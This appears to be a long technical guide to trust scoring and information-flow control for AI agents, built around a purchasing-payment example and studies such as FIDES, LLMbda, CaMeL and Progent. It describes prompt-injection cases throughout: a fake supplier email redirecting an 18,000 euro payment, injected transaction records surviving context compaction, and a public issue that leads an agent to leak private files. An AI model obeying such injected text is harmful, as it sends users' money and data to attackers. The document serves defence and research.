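
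This gives a belief of 0.603, a disbelief of 0.038 and an uncertainty of 0.359 for the second carrier, and its score falls from 0.923 to 0.782. If the partner had received the carrier's record from another firm with the same track record as an adviser, the score would fall again, to 0.688. Longer chains bring the score closer to the base rate.

The company's distrust of the partner adds to its uncertainty about the carrier, but not to its disbelief. This makes sense if bad advice is mostly careless, because a careless adviser's praise provides little information either way. This treatment would be wrong for an adviser who reliably recommends the opposite of the truth, and Jøsang's draft book includes a separate rule for that case. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) proposes a general requirement that belief in a report never exceed trust in its source. The formula meets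 this requirement, since 0.603 is below 0.667.

The original beta system weights a participant's feedback according to that participant's own reputation. But a carrier's punctuality may not indicate whether it describes its friends and rivals accurately. Trust schemes for vehicles therefore separate functional trust, which concerns how a vehicle itself behaves, from recommendation trust, as *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024) reports. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) takes the same approach for networks of language-model agents. Each agent rates how well a peer behaves and, separately, how honestly it reports on others, then combines direct experience and reports into an overall reputation.

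### Copies are not corroboration

Independent records of the same source can be combined by adding their counts. If a second office of the purchasing company has checked 20 other notices from the first carrier and found 18 correct, the totals are 65 correct and 5 wrong. The score becomes 66/72, or 0.917, and the uncertainty falls from 0.038 to 0.028. The formula for cumulative fusion in subjective logic gives the same result.

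Adding counts from several offices works only if no evidence is counted twice, a condition Jøsang and Ismail state explicitly. If ten offices each report that a new carrier was right in both of its notices, but all are quoting the same two notices, adding their counts gives 20 out of 20 and a score of 0.955 instead of the correct 0.75. With a longer record, the error is harder to see in the score. Counting the first carrier's 47 out of 50 ten times raises its score only from 0.923 to 0.938, but cuts the uncertainty to about a tenth of its correct value.

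The same error can occur with single claims. Suppose two feeds are each right 90% of the time about whether a parcel has arrived, and arrival and non-arrival were equally likely beforehand. If the feeds err independently and both report an arrival, the odds that the parcel arrived are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. If one feed just repeats the other, the probability remains 90%. The agent's stored note repeats the supplier's email in the same way, but an analyst who didn't know this might grade the claim 1, "confirmed by other sources".

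For dependent sources, subjective logic averages the opinions instead of adding up their evidence, so combining two copies of an opinion gives the same opinion. *PaTAS* (2025), which applies subjective logic to neural networks, likewise bases its method of combination on whether the sources are correlated. No formula can detect the correlation from the opinions alone, so a program needs a record of where each report came from. Without one, averaging is safer because repeating an opinion can't make the result more certain.

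### Older evidence

A carrier that was accurate three years ago may have changed its software since. The score from counts doesn't account for such changes because, as ElSalamouny (2009) points out, the beta model assumes that each source has a fixed probability of success.

The usual remedy is a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Each time a new report arrives, the program multiplies the old counts by $\lambda$ and then adds the new result:

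$$r \leftarrow \lambda r + r_{\text{new}}, \qquad s \leftarrow \lambda s + s_{\text{new}}$$

At $\lambda = 1$ old reports count as much as new ones, and at $\lambda = 0$ only the latest report counts. Suppose a source with a perfect record of 50 reports begins to get everything wrong. At $\lambda = 1$, its score falls below 0.5 only at the 51st error. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the score of a source with a long perfect record falls below 0.5 at the seventh error.

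Lowering $\lambda$ makes the score respond faster to a change in a source's behaviour, but it also limits how high the score can go. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the combined weight of all past reports can never exceed 10, so the uncertainty never drops below 2/12 and even a source that has never been wrong can't score above 0.917. A company that also required a score of 0.95 would accidentally exclude every source. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.99 raises the maximum score to 0.990 but slows the response to a change. The best value depends on how often sources change their behaviour, which the company usually doesn't know.

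Evidence can also age when no new reports arrive. A program can multiply belief and disbelief by a number slightly below 1 at regular intervals and add the amount removed to the uncertainty. *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) adapts discounting in this way to allow for possible changes in the quantity being measured. If the company used a factor of 0.99 per day and received nothing from the carrier for 100 days, the carrier's score would fall from 0.923 to about 0.65, with an uncertainty of 0.65, and the company would again be treating it almost as an unknown source.

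### Scoring messages from the roadside

A car joining a main road may be unable to see past a building on the corner. A roadside unit, with sensors on poles and a transmitter, can send the car a list of the vehicles and cyclists it can't see. If the list omits one, the car may pull out in front of it. In *A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information*, Müller, Gabb and Buchholz (2019) developed a method for the car to score the unit using four tests as it approaches the junction.

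- The prediction test compares the path forecast for each object with the positions the unit later reports.
- The map test compares where objects appear across each lane with a pattern recorded when the unit was installed and working correctly.
- The perception test compares the unit's list with the objects the car can detect itself. An object missing from the list counts heavily against the unit.
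- The localisation test compares the car's position according to the unit with the car's own precise positioning system.

The program turns each result into an opinion and fuses the four opinions. For the same amount of evidence, it gives the perception and localisation tests more weight than the prediction and map tests, which rely entirely on the unit's own data. However, the perception and localisation tests usually have less evidence because they work only when the car is already close.

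The researchers recorded 14 approaches to one city junction over two days and labelled them by hand. The unit worked correctly in seven and made errors, such as missed objects, in the other seven. It scored above 85% in every correct recording and below 75% in every faulty one. In one recording, the car's scanner detected a bicycle that was missing from the unit's list. The perception score dropped sharply, then recovered slowly as later reports matched. The recordings contained no fault that the map test could catch, so the researchers shifted the reported positions east. A shift of 2.25 metres made the reported paths of cars cross houses, and the map test's score fell to zero.

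The separation is clear, but it comes from 14 recordings at a single junction, and a threshold between 75% and 85% would need testing on recordings from other junctions. The study covers faults but not security. An attacker controlling the unit could probably pass the prediction and map tests by inventing a vehicle that drives smoothly along a mapped lane where the car can't see it.

Müller, Meuser and colleagues (2019), in *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems*, consider many vehicles and roadside units that observe the same traffic. They argue that a reputation built on past experience reacts too slowly when a sensor fails or an attacker takes over a vehicle, so they also compare current reports with each other. A central broker, which the mobile network operator could run, distributes the reports and resolves conflicts. It discounts each report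 according to the source's reliability and the report's age and distance, then groups the reports that agree. It uses the largest group as its reference, so several vehicles with poor scores can overrule a roadside unit with an excellent score. The broker then lowers its trust in any source whose report conflicts too strongly with the reference.

In a simulated junction, two vehicles colluded to discredit an honest roadside unit by reporting the same false position, unaware that a third vehicle was approaching. With the threshold in its best range, the broker identified both attackers about 70% of the time and at least one of them about 80% of the time. The attack succeeded in 5.7% to 11.7% of cases. Successful exchanges within one group of vehicles count as partly dependent evidence, so members raise each other's scores more slowly. The broker can also use hidden observers, trusted participants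 that measure the traffic but send nothing until they detect a false report.

A larger simulation covered the traffic of Cologne, with 10% of participants misbehaving. At one setting, the comparison detected about 45% of false reports and wrongly flagged about 10% of honest ones. Müller, Meuser and colleagues then made a rough calculation in which the broker excludes a participant after three detections in a batch of three reports. After 15 batches, or 45 reports, it would have excluded

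$$1-(1-0.45^3)^{15} \approx 76.1\%$$

of the misbehaving participants and only 1.49% of the honest ones.

The paper describes this as a matter of minutes at normal reporting rates. That speed is also a reason for caution, because exclusions would continue after 45 reports. By the same arithmetic, after 450 reports the broker would have excluded nearly all the misbehaving participants, but also about 14% of the honest ones. The calculation also treats false alarms as independent. A misaligned sensor on an honest car would produce them in clusters, and the broker would exclude that car much sooner. A real system would need some way to readmit participants.

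### Why a good record can be worthless

A score based on past counts estimates how often a source will be right if it keeps behaving as it has. An attacker who steals the carrier's login credentials also gets the carrier's score of 0.923, so the first false notice will arrive with the same score as the true ones before it.

A source can also build a good record to abuse it later. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned by making honest sales and praising each other. Those ratings made the offer credible until just before payment, when the buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through.

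Faster updating helps only after the first loss. Suppose a carrier has been right 100 times out of 100, for a score of 0.990, and then sends one false notice that releases the 18,000 euro payment. By the time someone discovers the error, the company has already paid. The score then falls to 0.981, or from almost 0.917 to 0.833 with a forgetting factor of 0.9.

There are partial defences. Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting each transaction by its value, so that 50 honest deliveries of cheap stationery give little reason to trust a seller with one large payment. Mutual praise can't raise scores if participants don't rate each other. *MiniRep* (2026), for example, tests beta reputation on agents that debate a question, and updates their scores from a measure of answer quality instead of the agents' opinions of one another. Neither defence helps against a stolen login. Comparing the source with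 others does help, as in the vehicle studies, but only if enough honest sources observe the same thing.

A source with a bad record may also be able to discard it by registering again under a new name. With the uniform prior, a newcomer starts at 0.5, while a source that was right in one report out of ten scores 0.167. Starting newcomers near zero removes the incentive to re-register but makes it hard for honest newcomers to gain trust. The vehicle broker avoids this problem by linking every temporary pseudonym to a permanent identity.

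A source's record can become misleading even when the source has not changed. Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent Trust Decisions with Subjective Logic*, use the example of a military sensor whose failures usually follow sandstorms, so its average over all weather is the wrong number to use after one. If the sensor is in enemy-controlled territory, the enemy may be deceiving it, and the record can't show whether this is happening. They keep the opinion of the source separate from an opinion of how well its record applies now. Full confidence that the record applies leaves the opinion of the source unchanged, complete uncertainty makes that opinion completely uncertain, and no level of confidence can increase belief. No standard operator in subjective logic met all their requirements, so they defined a new one. They leave open how to estimate the confidence, so someone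 must still recognize when conditions make the record less applicable.

### When to use a score and when to use a label

A score suits a source that makes the same kind of report many times, if someone can check the reports afterwards and the errors are mostly accidental. It is also easier to justify when a single error does little harm. An origin label is better when an adversary could choose when the error happens, or when one error would do more harm than the company can accept. For example, a stranger who has sent 30 truthful emails can still send a false bank account number in the next one.

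A track-record score is meaningless for instructions, which are neither correct nor incorrect. When a finance manager asks for an invoice to be paid, for example, only the manager's authority matters.

Even for a suitable source, the score alone doesn't determine whether consulting it will help. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this also depends on how good the model would be on its own. In an invented case, a model answers 80% of questions correctly without help, 95% when the source suggests a correct answer, and 40% when it suggests a wrong one. If the source is right with probability $r$, consulting it improves the result only when

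$$0.95\,r + 0.40\,(1-r) > 0.80$$

which requires $r$ to be above 0.73. For a weaker model with rates of 50%, 90% and 20%, the threshold is 0.43. A source that is right 60% of the time would help the weaker model and harm the stronger one. A company that changes its model should therefore reconsider its thresholds, even if none of its sources has changed.

Scores and labels can work together. *SkillCorpus* adds up to 0.10 to the rating of sources on a short, hand-picked list, so the rating combines a manual judgement with a track record. This is reasonable for ranking skills by quality, but in a payment system it would let a good enough record make up for the wrong origin. The purchasing company should check the label first and use scores only among the inputs that pass, such as the carrier's delivery notices.

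The supplier register needs a track-record score as well as a trusted label because the label doesn't keep its entries up to date. The company could call a sample of suppliers each year and count how many listed accounts were still correct. A low score would be a reason to update the register more often.

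## Carrying the level through the system's own processing

Labels and scores describe an input as it arrives, but an agent seldom uses it unchanged. The drafts, summaries and notes the agent makes from the input need labels too. Otherwise an attacker could remove a label by having the agent rephrase the input.

### The least trusted input sets the label

The basic rule of label propagation gives derived data the least trusted label among its inputs. On a two-level scale, the result is trusted only if every input was. With sets of possible writers, the result's set is the union of the inputs' sets:

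$$W(y) = W(x_1) \cup W(x_2) \cup \dots \cup W(x_n)$$

If purchasing staff and the carrier each wrote half of a document, either could have put something into the combined text. To preserve confidentiality, only people allowed to read every input may read the result.

Ordinary code can track which inputs a calculation used. The product of a price and an exchange rate takes the lower of their two trust labels, and an email stored elsewhere doesn't affect it. A language model's inputs can't be separated this way, because any word in the prompt may affect any word of the output. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from a simple agent in which every model output takes the combined label of the whole conversation so far.

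Applied to the purchasing agent, the rule has the following effect:

| Step | What enters the prompt | Label of that item | Label of the model's next output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finance manager's request | Trusted | Trusted |
| 2 | Delivery notice | Trusted, for deliveries only | Trusted |
| 3 | Email about the new account | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 4 | Account number from the register | Trusted | Untrusted |

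After step 4, the model drafts a payment to the correct account from the register. The draft is still untrusted, because the email could have influenced anything in it, including the decision to pay. A policy check that accepts only trusted payments will refuse this one and every later one in the same conversation. The register's remarks field would have had the same effect even without the email.

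Security researchers call this label creep. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks, the simple agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks without policy checks and 37.5% with them. Dropping the rule would make the attack possible again, because the email might have influenced the payment. The remedies either keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions or establish that a particular output didn't need that text.

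### Hiding untrusted results in variables

Costa and colleagues built a planner called FIDES. A planner is the program that decides what the model sees and forwards the model's tool calls. FIDES handles a tool result in four steps.

1. It compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation.
2. If a field would lower the conversation's trust level, FIDES stores the field with its label under a new variable name and puts only the name into the prompt.
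3. The main model can use that name as an argument when it requests another tool call.
4. FIDES replaces the name with the stored text and its label, and the policy check then examines the completed call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack. The model requests the emails, receives a name for them, such as `#read_emails_0`, and asks to send a message with that name as its body. The model chose the action and the recipient in a trusted conversation, and only the body of the message is untrusted. A policy can then require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted body.

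The purchasing agent could forward the supplier's email to purchasing staff in this way without reading it. Its conversation would stay trusted, so it could still pay the account in the register. FIDES would also hide the register's remarks but show the account number that appears beside them.

Variables are enough only when the agent's next steps don't depend on the hidden text. Costa and colleagues call such a task data independent, meaning that the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would solve it whatever the data contained. "Forward the email" is data independent, but adding "if it mentions a bank account" makes the next step depend on the text. The main model can have FIDES reveal a variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label.

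A model may also guess instead of checking hidden data. In one test, the user asked for a password change if any recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES had hidden the transactions' subject lines, and GPT-4o changed the password based only on a large amount, without checking them. This broke no policy, but GPT-4o probably needed the subject lines to decide.

### An isolated model with a fixed answer format

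For tasks that depend on the hidden text, FIDES offers a second, isolated model. The main model sends it a question, the names of the variables to read and a format for the answer. The isolated model can read the untrusted text but can't call any tools. Constrained decoding, which lets a model generate only text that fits a given format, limits the answer to yes or no, or to an item from a fixed list. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable whose label includes the trust level and the type of answer.

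To schedule a meeting requested by email, the main model first has the isolated model check whether any email contains such a request, and reads only the answer. If there is one, the isolated model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the main model passes to the calendar without reading it.

An answer with $n$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit of outside influence and a choice among four departments carries at most two. Answers this small cannot contain an instruction to the main model, so a policy may allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted text.

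The limit applies to each answer separately. A ten-digit account number contains about 33.2 bits, so 34 yes-or-no answers could reveal one. FIDES's rule for combining labels would not prevent this, because two yes-or-no answers together still have the yes-or-no type. A company that makes this exception should also limit how many questions the agent may ask about one source.

A single bit can also be enough for an attacker. If the agent asks whether an email confirms that the goods have arrived, a false yes could release 18,000 euros. The attacker could well produce that answer, since the isolated model is as open to prompt injection as any other. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so it is supported only by reasoning about its design.

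### Dropping labels that made no difference

The untrusted text in a prompt often contributes nothing to the answer. For example, when a user asks for New York's population, a search might return a trusted page and an untrusted one that both give the figure. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to keep only the labels of inputs that influenced the output.

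Their program lets the model answer from all the documents $C$ as usual. Then it removes the documents that are less trusted than some level $L'$ and measures how probable the model finds the same answer $y$ to the question $x$ with the remaining documents, $C_{L'}$. The more trusted label is acceptable if

$$U(y \mid x, C) - U(y \mid x, C_{L'}) \leq \lambda$$

Here $U$ is negative perplexity, where perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, and $\lambda$ is a tolerance someone has to choose. In a hypothetical case, the purchasing agent's answer about a delivery has a mean token probability of 0.80 with the supplier's email in the prompt and 0.78 without it. Perplexity rises only from 1.25 to 1.28, so the email hardly affected the answer. For an answer that quotes the new account number, the mean might fall to 0.10 without the email, a perplexity of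 10, which shows that the answer depends on the email.

The program runs the model again with only the remaining documents and returns the new answer, rather than relabeling the old one. The removed text can't have influenced this new answer, so a mistake in the influence test can make the answer worse but can't give untrusted text a trusted label. An attacker can still cause a refusal by changing the first answer so much that the trusted documents no longer support it.

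Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method mainly on two sizes of Llama 2, a model family from 2023. In a synthetic test with 14 documents per question, each with a different label, the method found exactly the right sets of documents for 86% of questions. Asking the larger model which documents it had used worked for 13%. The method did worse on news articles, where 647 of 3,465 questions allowed a better label. It found that label for 57% of the 647 with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one, even when the search step supplied every relevant article. In about a fifth of the cases where the method raised the label, it had dropped an article the answer needed.

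The results depend heavily on $\lambda$ and worsen when it is too high or too low. The method also needs extra model calls, only a few with two trust levels but potentially very many with many labels. It can't help when the task requires the untrusted text.

All these methods need access to the program around the model. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) works with agents that can't be modified. It runs the agent in a virtual machine and observes only the files and network requests that cross the machine's boundary. Its monitor stores the values that came from trusted sources and treats a value in an outgoing action as trusted if it matches one of them, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing.

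The payment to the registered account would pass this test even after the agent had read the email. However, matching fails if the model rewrites the value, and it doesn't identify the source when two sources contain the same value. A dishonest supplier already in the register could ask the agent to pay another company's invoice into the supplier's own account, and the account number would match a trusted value.

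### What the proofs cover

FIDES comes with a proof of a property called explicit secrecy. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be two versions of the agent's stored data that agree on everything public and differ only in secrets, and let $g$ be the effect of one particular sequence of steps. Then

$$d_1 =_{\text{public}} d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_{\text{public}} g(d_2)$$

If the sequence of tool calls stays the same, changing the secrets has no effect that an outsider can see. Costa and colleagues work this out for confidentiality and state in their conclusion that label tracking can enforce the same property for integrity, so that untrusted data can't flow directly into trusted data.

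The proof does not cover an attacker's influence over which steps the agent takes and in what order. Suppose a policy lets the agent take a yes or no from the supplier's email, and the agent uses it to decide whether to pay today or at the end of the month. The amount and the account come from trusted sources, and no untrusted text enters the payment, but an outsider has chosen the date. FIDES deliberately permits such influence because ruling it out would, in effect, forbid almost any call with public effects once the agent had made a call that might read secrets.

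Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, aim for noninterference, the stronger property, which also covers influence through the choice of steps. Their LLMbda calculus is a small programming language for writing agents. Every value and the conversation with the model have labels. The interpreter, which runs the code, also keeps a label for its current position, based on the data that determined whether it got there.

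That last label is easy to handle wrongly. In the program below, only `email_says_urgent` is untrusted at the start:

```python
ask_first = True
pay_now = True
if email_says_urgent:
    ask_first = False
if ask_first:
    pay_now = False
if pay_now:
    pay_invoice()
```

If the email describes the payment as urgent, the program sets `ask_first` to false under an untrusted condition, which makes `ask_first` untrusted. The program then skips the line that would set `pay_now` to false. A tracker that updates labels only for lines that run leaves `pay_now` trusted, and the payment goes ahead. If the email doesn't describe the payment as urgent, the payment doesn't happen. The email's content therefore determines whether the payment happens, but `pay_now` is labeled trusted in both cases.

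Garby and colleagues found this flaw in CaMeL, a defence in which the main model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels while running it. In their example, a secret bank balance determined whether an email was sent. In LLMbda, a running program can alter only the conversation, and the interpreter stops the run if an untrusted condition would cause the program to add a message to a trusted conversation.

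Their theorem compares two runs whose inputs differ only in untrusted data. Because language models choose words partly at random, it concerns the probabilities of the trusted results. These may differ only because some runs never finish. If $\mathrm{div}$ is the probability that a run doesn't finish, the distance between the two sets of probabilities is at most

$$\Delta(\mu, \nu) \leq \frac{\mathrm{div}(\mu) + \mathrm{div}(\nu)}{2}$$

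If 2% of runs fail to finish with one email and 4% with another, swapping one email for the other can shift the probabilities of trusted results by at most three percentage points. The theorem holds for every program in the language, including code the model writes while the agent runs. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a proof checker, and the proofs cover the same interpreter that calls the model.

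Refusing to continue also reveals about one bit of information per run, which matters little unless an attacker can trigger refusals repeatedly. CaMeL restarts failed programs from a loop outside its label tracking, so an attacker could learn a secret one refusal at a time. In LLMbda, agents have to run this restart loop inside the tracked language.

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) impose the same condition on a system that checks programs before they run. In their example, an agent compiles a bibliography by writing code in Haskell, a language with strict types. Only the function that fetches an entry from the DBLP publication database can create a value of type `Trusted Bib`, and only such values can go into the file. The agent's code can sort and select entries, but the type checker rejects any program that creates its own. The guarantee covers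 the whole system only if the developer's own code, including the part that retries after errors, is written in the same language.

### Summaries and stored notes

Even correct tracking fails if the system loses the labels when it rewrites or stores the conversation. Coding agents routinely rewrite conversations. When one gets too long, a model condenses the earlier part into a summary, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the program inserted the summary as a user message, so text from web pages and tool results gained the user's trust level.

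The researchers tested the consequences with Progent, a defence that derives a list of permitted actions from the user's latest message. In one case, a user asked about March spending, and a transaction record contained an instruction to pay an attacker. Progent blocked the payment because the user hadn't asked for one. The summary then listed the payment as unfinished work, and Progent's next list permitted it.

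In 30 banking runs, 16 of the policies that Progent derived from a summary named the attacker's account. When the researchers supplied the same kind of summary as a tool result, none of 28 did. A small model, told to preserve account numbers, wrote the summaries. The researchers also had Progent write a new policy for each request, while its own integrations write one per session. Those choices probably raised the rate, but the comparison still shows that the failure was caused by where the summary was placed.

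In their summaries, more capable models flagged injected instructions but rarely flagged false data. In one test, the user had already named the account for the rent, and an attacker's notice gave a different one. Policies based on the summaries allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another, while policies based on the user's words never allowed it.

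Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Let $p_L$ be the probability that a check working from text alone accepts a value from a legitimate record, and $p_A$ the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. Then

$$p_L - p_A \leq \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A)$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the texts the check sees in the two cases. If the forger copies the format and typical values of genuine records exactly, the distance is zero, and the check accepts both equally often.

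The solution is to let the agent read the summary but give the policy generator only the user's own messages, word for word. The system attaches a cryptographic code to each message on arrival and later verifies that the list of messages is complete and in order. Without the completeness check, an attacker could leave out the message in which the finance manager cancelled a payment. If any check fails, the agent gets no permissions. In 40 attacked runs with this protection, no attacker action succeeded.

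Stored notes need to keep their trust labels too, because an agent may read them weeks later in a new conversation. Hempel and colleagues require that any location the agent writes to inherit the combined labels of everything the agent read before writing. Under this rule, the purchasing agent's note about the supplier's new bank stays untrusted in every later session. The system has to store the label where the agent can't edit it and reapply it whenever it loads the note. Fei and colleagues point out that some agents can edit a project's instruction file, which the next session loads as a user message.

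The rule covers everything the agent has read, even what it didn't use. If the agent opens a spam email and then updates its delivery log, the log becomes untrusted too, and label creep spreads from the conversation into storage. The company can reduce this by processing each email in its own short conversation. LLMbda supports this with `fork`, which runs a task in a temporary copy of the conversation and then restores the original. Adding `clear` gives the copy an empty history. Any answer the task returns keeps its label.

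### Who may raise a level

Some untrusted data eventually has to become usable. Endorsement is a deliberate, recorded decision to raise an input's trust level. In a KAIROS configuration that refused everything its policy couldn't approve, the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks. With a language model deciding the doubtful cases, it completed 85.1%, with about the same attack success rate.

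The person or program that endorses data should have authority over the decision the data will determine. For a bank account, that means purchasing staff. The KAIROS model has a narrower role, since it decides only the cases the policy refers to it and can't override a refusal. But it reads untrusted text when deciding those cases, which makes it a target. When attackers adapted their text to the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded. The successful attacks involved tasks in which the user had delegated authority to a document.

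LLMbda makes endorsement a separate command, `endorse`, so a reviewer can search for every place where a program raises a level. The command changes only the integrity label, so secret data stays secret. If the command runs because of an untrusted condition, it does not raise the integrity level. But no theorem can guarantee that raising the level of the endorsed data was justified.

In Garby and colleagues' test agent, the main model puts `endorse` commands into its plan before it reads any outside data, so attackers can't dictate them, though the model can still endorse something it shouldn't. With endorsement, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs using one model and 31 using another. Without it, those figures fell to 30 and 26. No attack succeeded with either model in either version. The samples are small, but the results suggest that careful endorsement can recover some useful work.

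An endorsement must rest on a check that an attacker can't pass by writing better text. A classifier that looks for injected instructions won't detect a false account number in an email, but a phone call to the supplier provides evidence from outside the email. When the system chooses from a fixed list, ordinary code can check that the answer is on the list. This limits what an attacker can achieve, but it doesn't show that the answer is true.

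An endorsement should also cover only the value that someone checked and the use they checked it for. It should lapse if the value changes, and endorsed text should never be able to endorse anything else. For the purchasing agent, the conditions could be:

| Data | Who may raise its level | Check | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New account number | Purchasing staff | Call to the supplier on a number already on file | Payments to this supplier |
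| Topic of an email, from a list of four | The developer, in advance | Ordinary code confirms that the answer is on the list | Choosing which department receives the email |
| Supplier's statement that the goods have arrived | Warehouse staff | Someone finds and counts the goods | Releasing payment of this invoice |
| Agent's stored note | Nobody | None | Background information only |

Once purchasing staff have confirmed the new number and corrected the register, the agent reads it from there as trusted data. The email and the note remain untrusted, so the phone call does not raise the trust level of a request in the same email to pay a deposit early.

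## Deciding which actions an input may influence

Labels and scores have no effect until the policy check uses them to stop or permit an action.

### Allow, refuse or ask

The check receives the name of the tool, its arguments and their labels. In Microsoft's prototype, it returns "allow", "deny" or "ask", and "ask" refers the call to a person. A server can supply a policy for each of its tools along with the tool's description, so a company should review that policy as carefully as the description.

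Asking a person to approve an action makes sense only if they can find out information the program lacks. A finance manager knows whether she meant to pay an invoice today, but she can't tell from a dialog box whether a ten-digit account number belongs to the supplier. If the number came from an email, the program should refuse the payment and prompt staff to phone the supplier.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules for FIDES:

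- **Consequential actions:** the call may run only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** a call that sends data may run only if everyone who would receive the data has the right to read it.

If $R$ is the set of people who can read a channel and $S$ is the set of people allowed to read the data, the second rule requires $R \subseteq S$.

The confidentiality rule alone doesn't stop prompt injection. An attacker could still make the agent send a false instruction to colleagues, since they are all allowed to read it. But the rule limits the damage by keeping private data from anyone without the right to see it. The rule on consequential actions alone lets the agent send private data to outsiders if nothing untrusted influenced the decision, on the assumption that the user intended it. That assumption is wrong when the model has misunderstood a harmless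 request, and then only the confidentiality rule prevents the leak.

### A policy for sending messages

Microsoft has published a complete policy for a tool that posts messages to a Teams channel. The policy works through four steps and stops at the first that applies.

1. If the conversation that produced the call is trusted, allow the message.
2. Otherwise, fetch the list of channel members. If all of them may read the content, allow the message.
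3. If some of them may not, ask the user, and name the members who would gain access.
4. In any other case, refuse.

In the published code, step 3 applies when the number of members without access is zero or more. That is always true once the program has both lists, so the policy presumably refuses only when the program can't get one of them. A company that wants a firm ban, such as never sending payroll data to outside guests, would have to put it before step 1.

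Microsoft's example of an accidental leak uses the same comparison for email. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered messages. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales, and another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not entitled to see them yet. Once the agent has read both, only people who could read both emails may read its reply:

$$\{\text{Alex}, \text{Priya}\} \cap \{\text{Alex}, \text{Marco}\} = \{\text{Alex}\}$$

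The agent therefore can't answer Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the result would be Alex and Marco, and the agent could reply by itself.

Step 1 of the Teams policy skips this comparison when the conversation is trusted. This allows a user to deliberately share a document more widely, but it also allows a model to share one in the wrong channel by mistake. Where secrecy matters more than convenience, a company could require both a trusted conversation and authorised readers.

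### Untrusted input, private data and a way out

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs three things in the same session: untrusted input to carry the instruction, access to private data, and a way to send data out. Microsoft calls this combination the "lethal trifecta." A policy can allow any two and block the third.

Researchers demonstrated an attack on coding agents in which an outsider opens an issue in a public repository and asks for information from a private one. The agent, working for a user who can read both, reads the issue, fetches the private files and posts their contents as a public comment. Microsoft's policy prevents this by barring an agent from posting to a public channel when its conversation is both untrusted and private. An agent that works only on public repositories, or only on private ones, can still complete its task on its own.

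Listing every channel through which data can leave the system is difficult. Emails and comments are obvious channels, but a link can also leak data if the agent writes a secret into the web address and a program loads it. Microsoft therefore counts links to unapproved sites as public channels. Even a web search reveals its query to the search provider, so Microsoft suggests that clients allow calls to read-only tools that contact outside systems only if all the arguments are public.

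This rule would do little to protect the purchasing company's 18,000 euros, because a payment to a fraudster reveals no secret. The rule on consequential actions is needed to stop the payment.

### The account number and the reference text

A payment has an account number, an amount and a reference that appears on the recipient's statement. The reference usually repeats an invoice number from the supplier's document, which is untrusted. If the policy required every argument to be trusted, it would block almost every payment.

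The policy can set a separate requirement for each argument instead. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, write the condition for a call to tool $f$ as

$$\ell \sqsubseteq \pi_f \quad\text{and}\quad \ell_i \sqsubseteq \pi_i \ \text{ for every argument } i$$

Here $\ell$ is the label of the decision to make the call, $\ell_i$ is the label of an argument, and each $\pi$ is the limit in the policy. The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means that the data is at least as trusted as the policy demands and no more confidential than it permits. For the purchasing agent, the limits could be:

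| Part of the payment | What a false value could do | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | Release money nobody agreed to pay | Trusted |
| Account number | Send 18,000 euros to a stranger | Only purchasing staff could have written it |
| Amount | Overpay the supplier | Trusted |
| Reference text | Delay the matching of payment and invoice | Any trust level, but the supplier must be allowed to read it |

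The reference text on a payment can still harm the recipient. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who makes a small transfer with an instruction hidden in this text. When the recipient's agent later reads the list of transactions, it sends the attacker $100. The payer can leave the field unrestricted, but the recipient's software must label it untrusted.

The tests of FIDES used a weaker rule for payments than the one in the table. The weaker rule required a trusted decision but ignored the labels of the arguments. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the agent passes the account number from a hidden, untrusted variable straight to the payment tool. The tested rule would allow this, so whoever wrote the bill would choose where the money goes. A company that copies the design needs the table's stricter rule for the account number.

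### FIDES on AgentDojo

The AgentDojo benchmark contains 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This guaranteed that the labels matched the attacks, and a real company can't expect its own labels to match so well.

With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted a few successes, but the researchers rejected them after inspecting them by hand. In some, the benchmark had counted a call that the check blocked. In others, the injected text made the agent recommend a particular place to visit. The policies don't cover what the agent tells its user, so an attacker can still influence a person who acts on the agent's advice.

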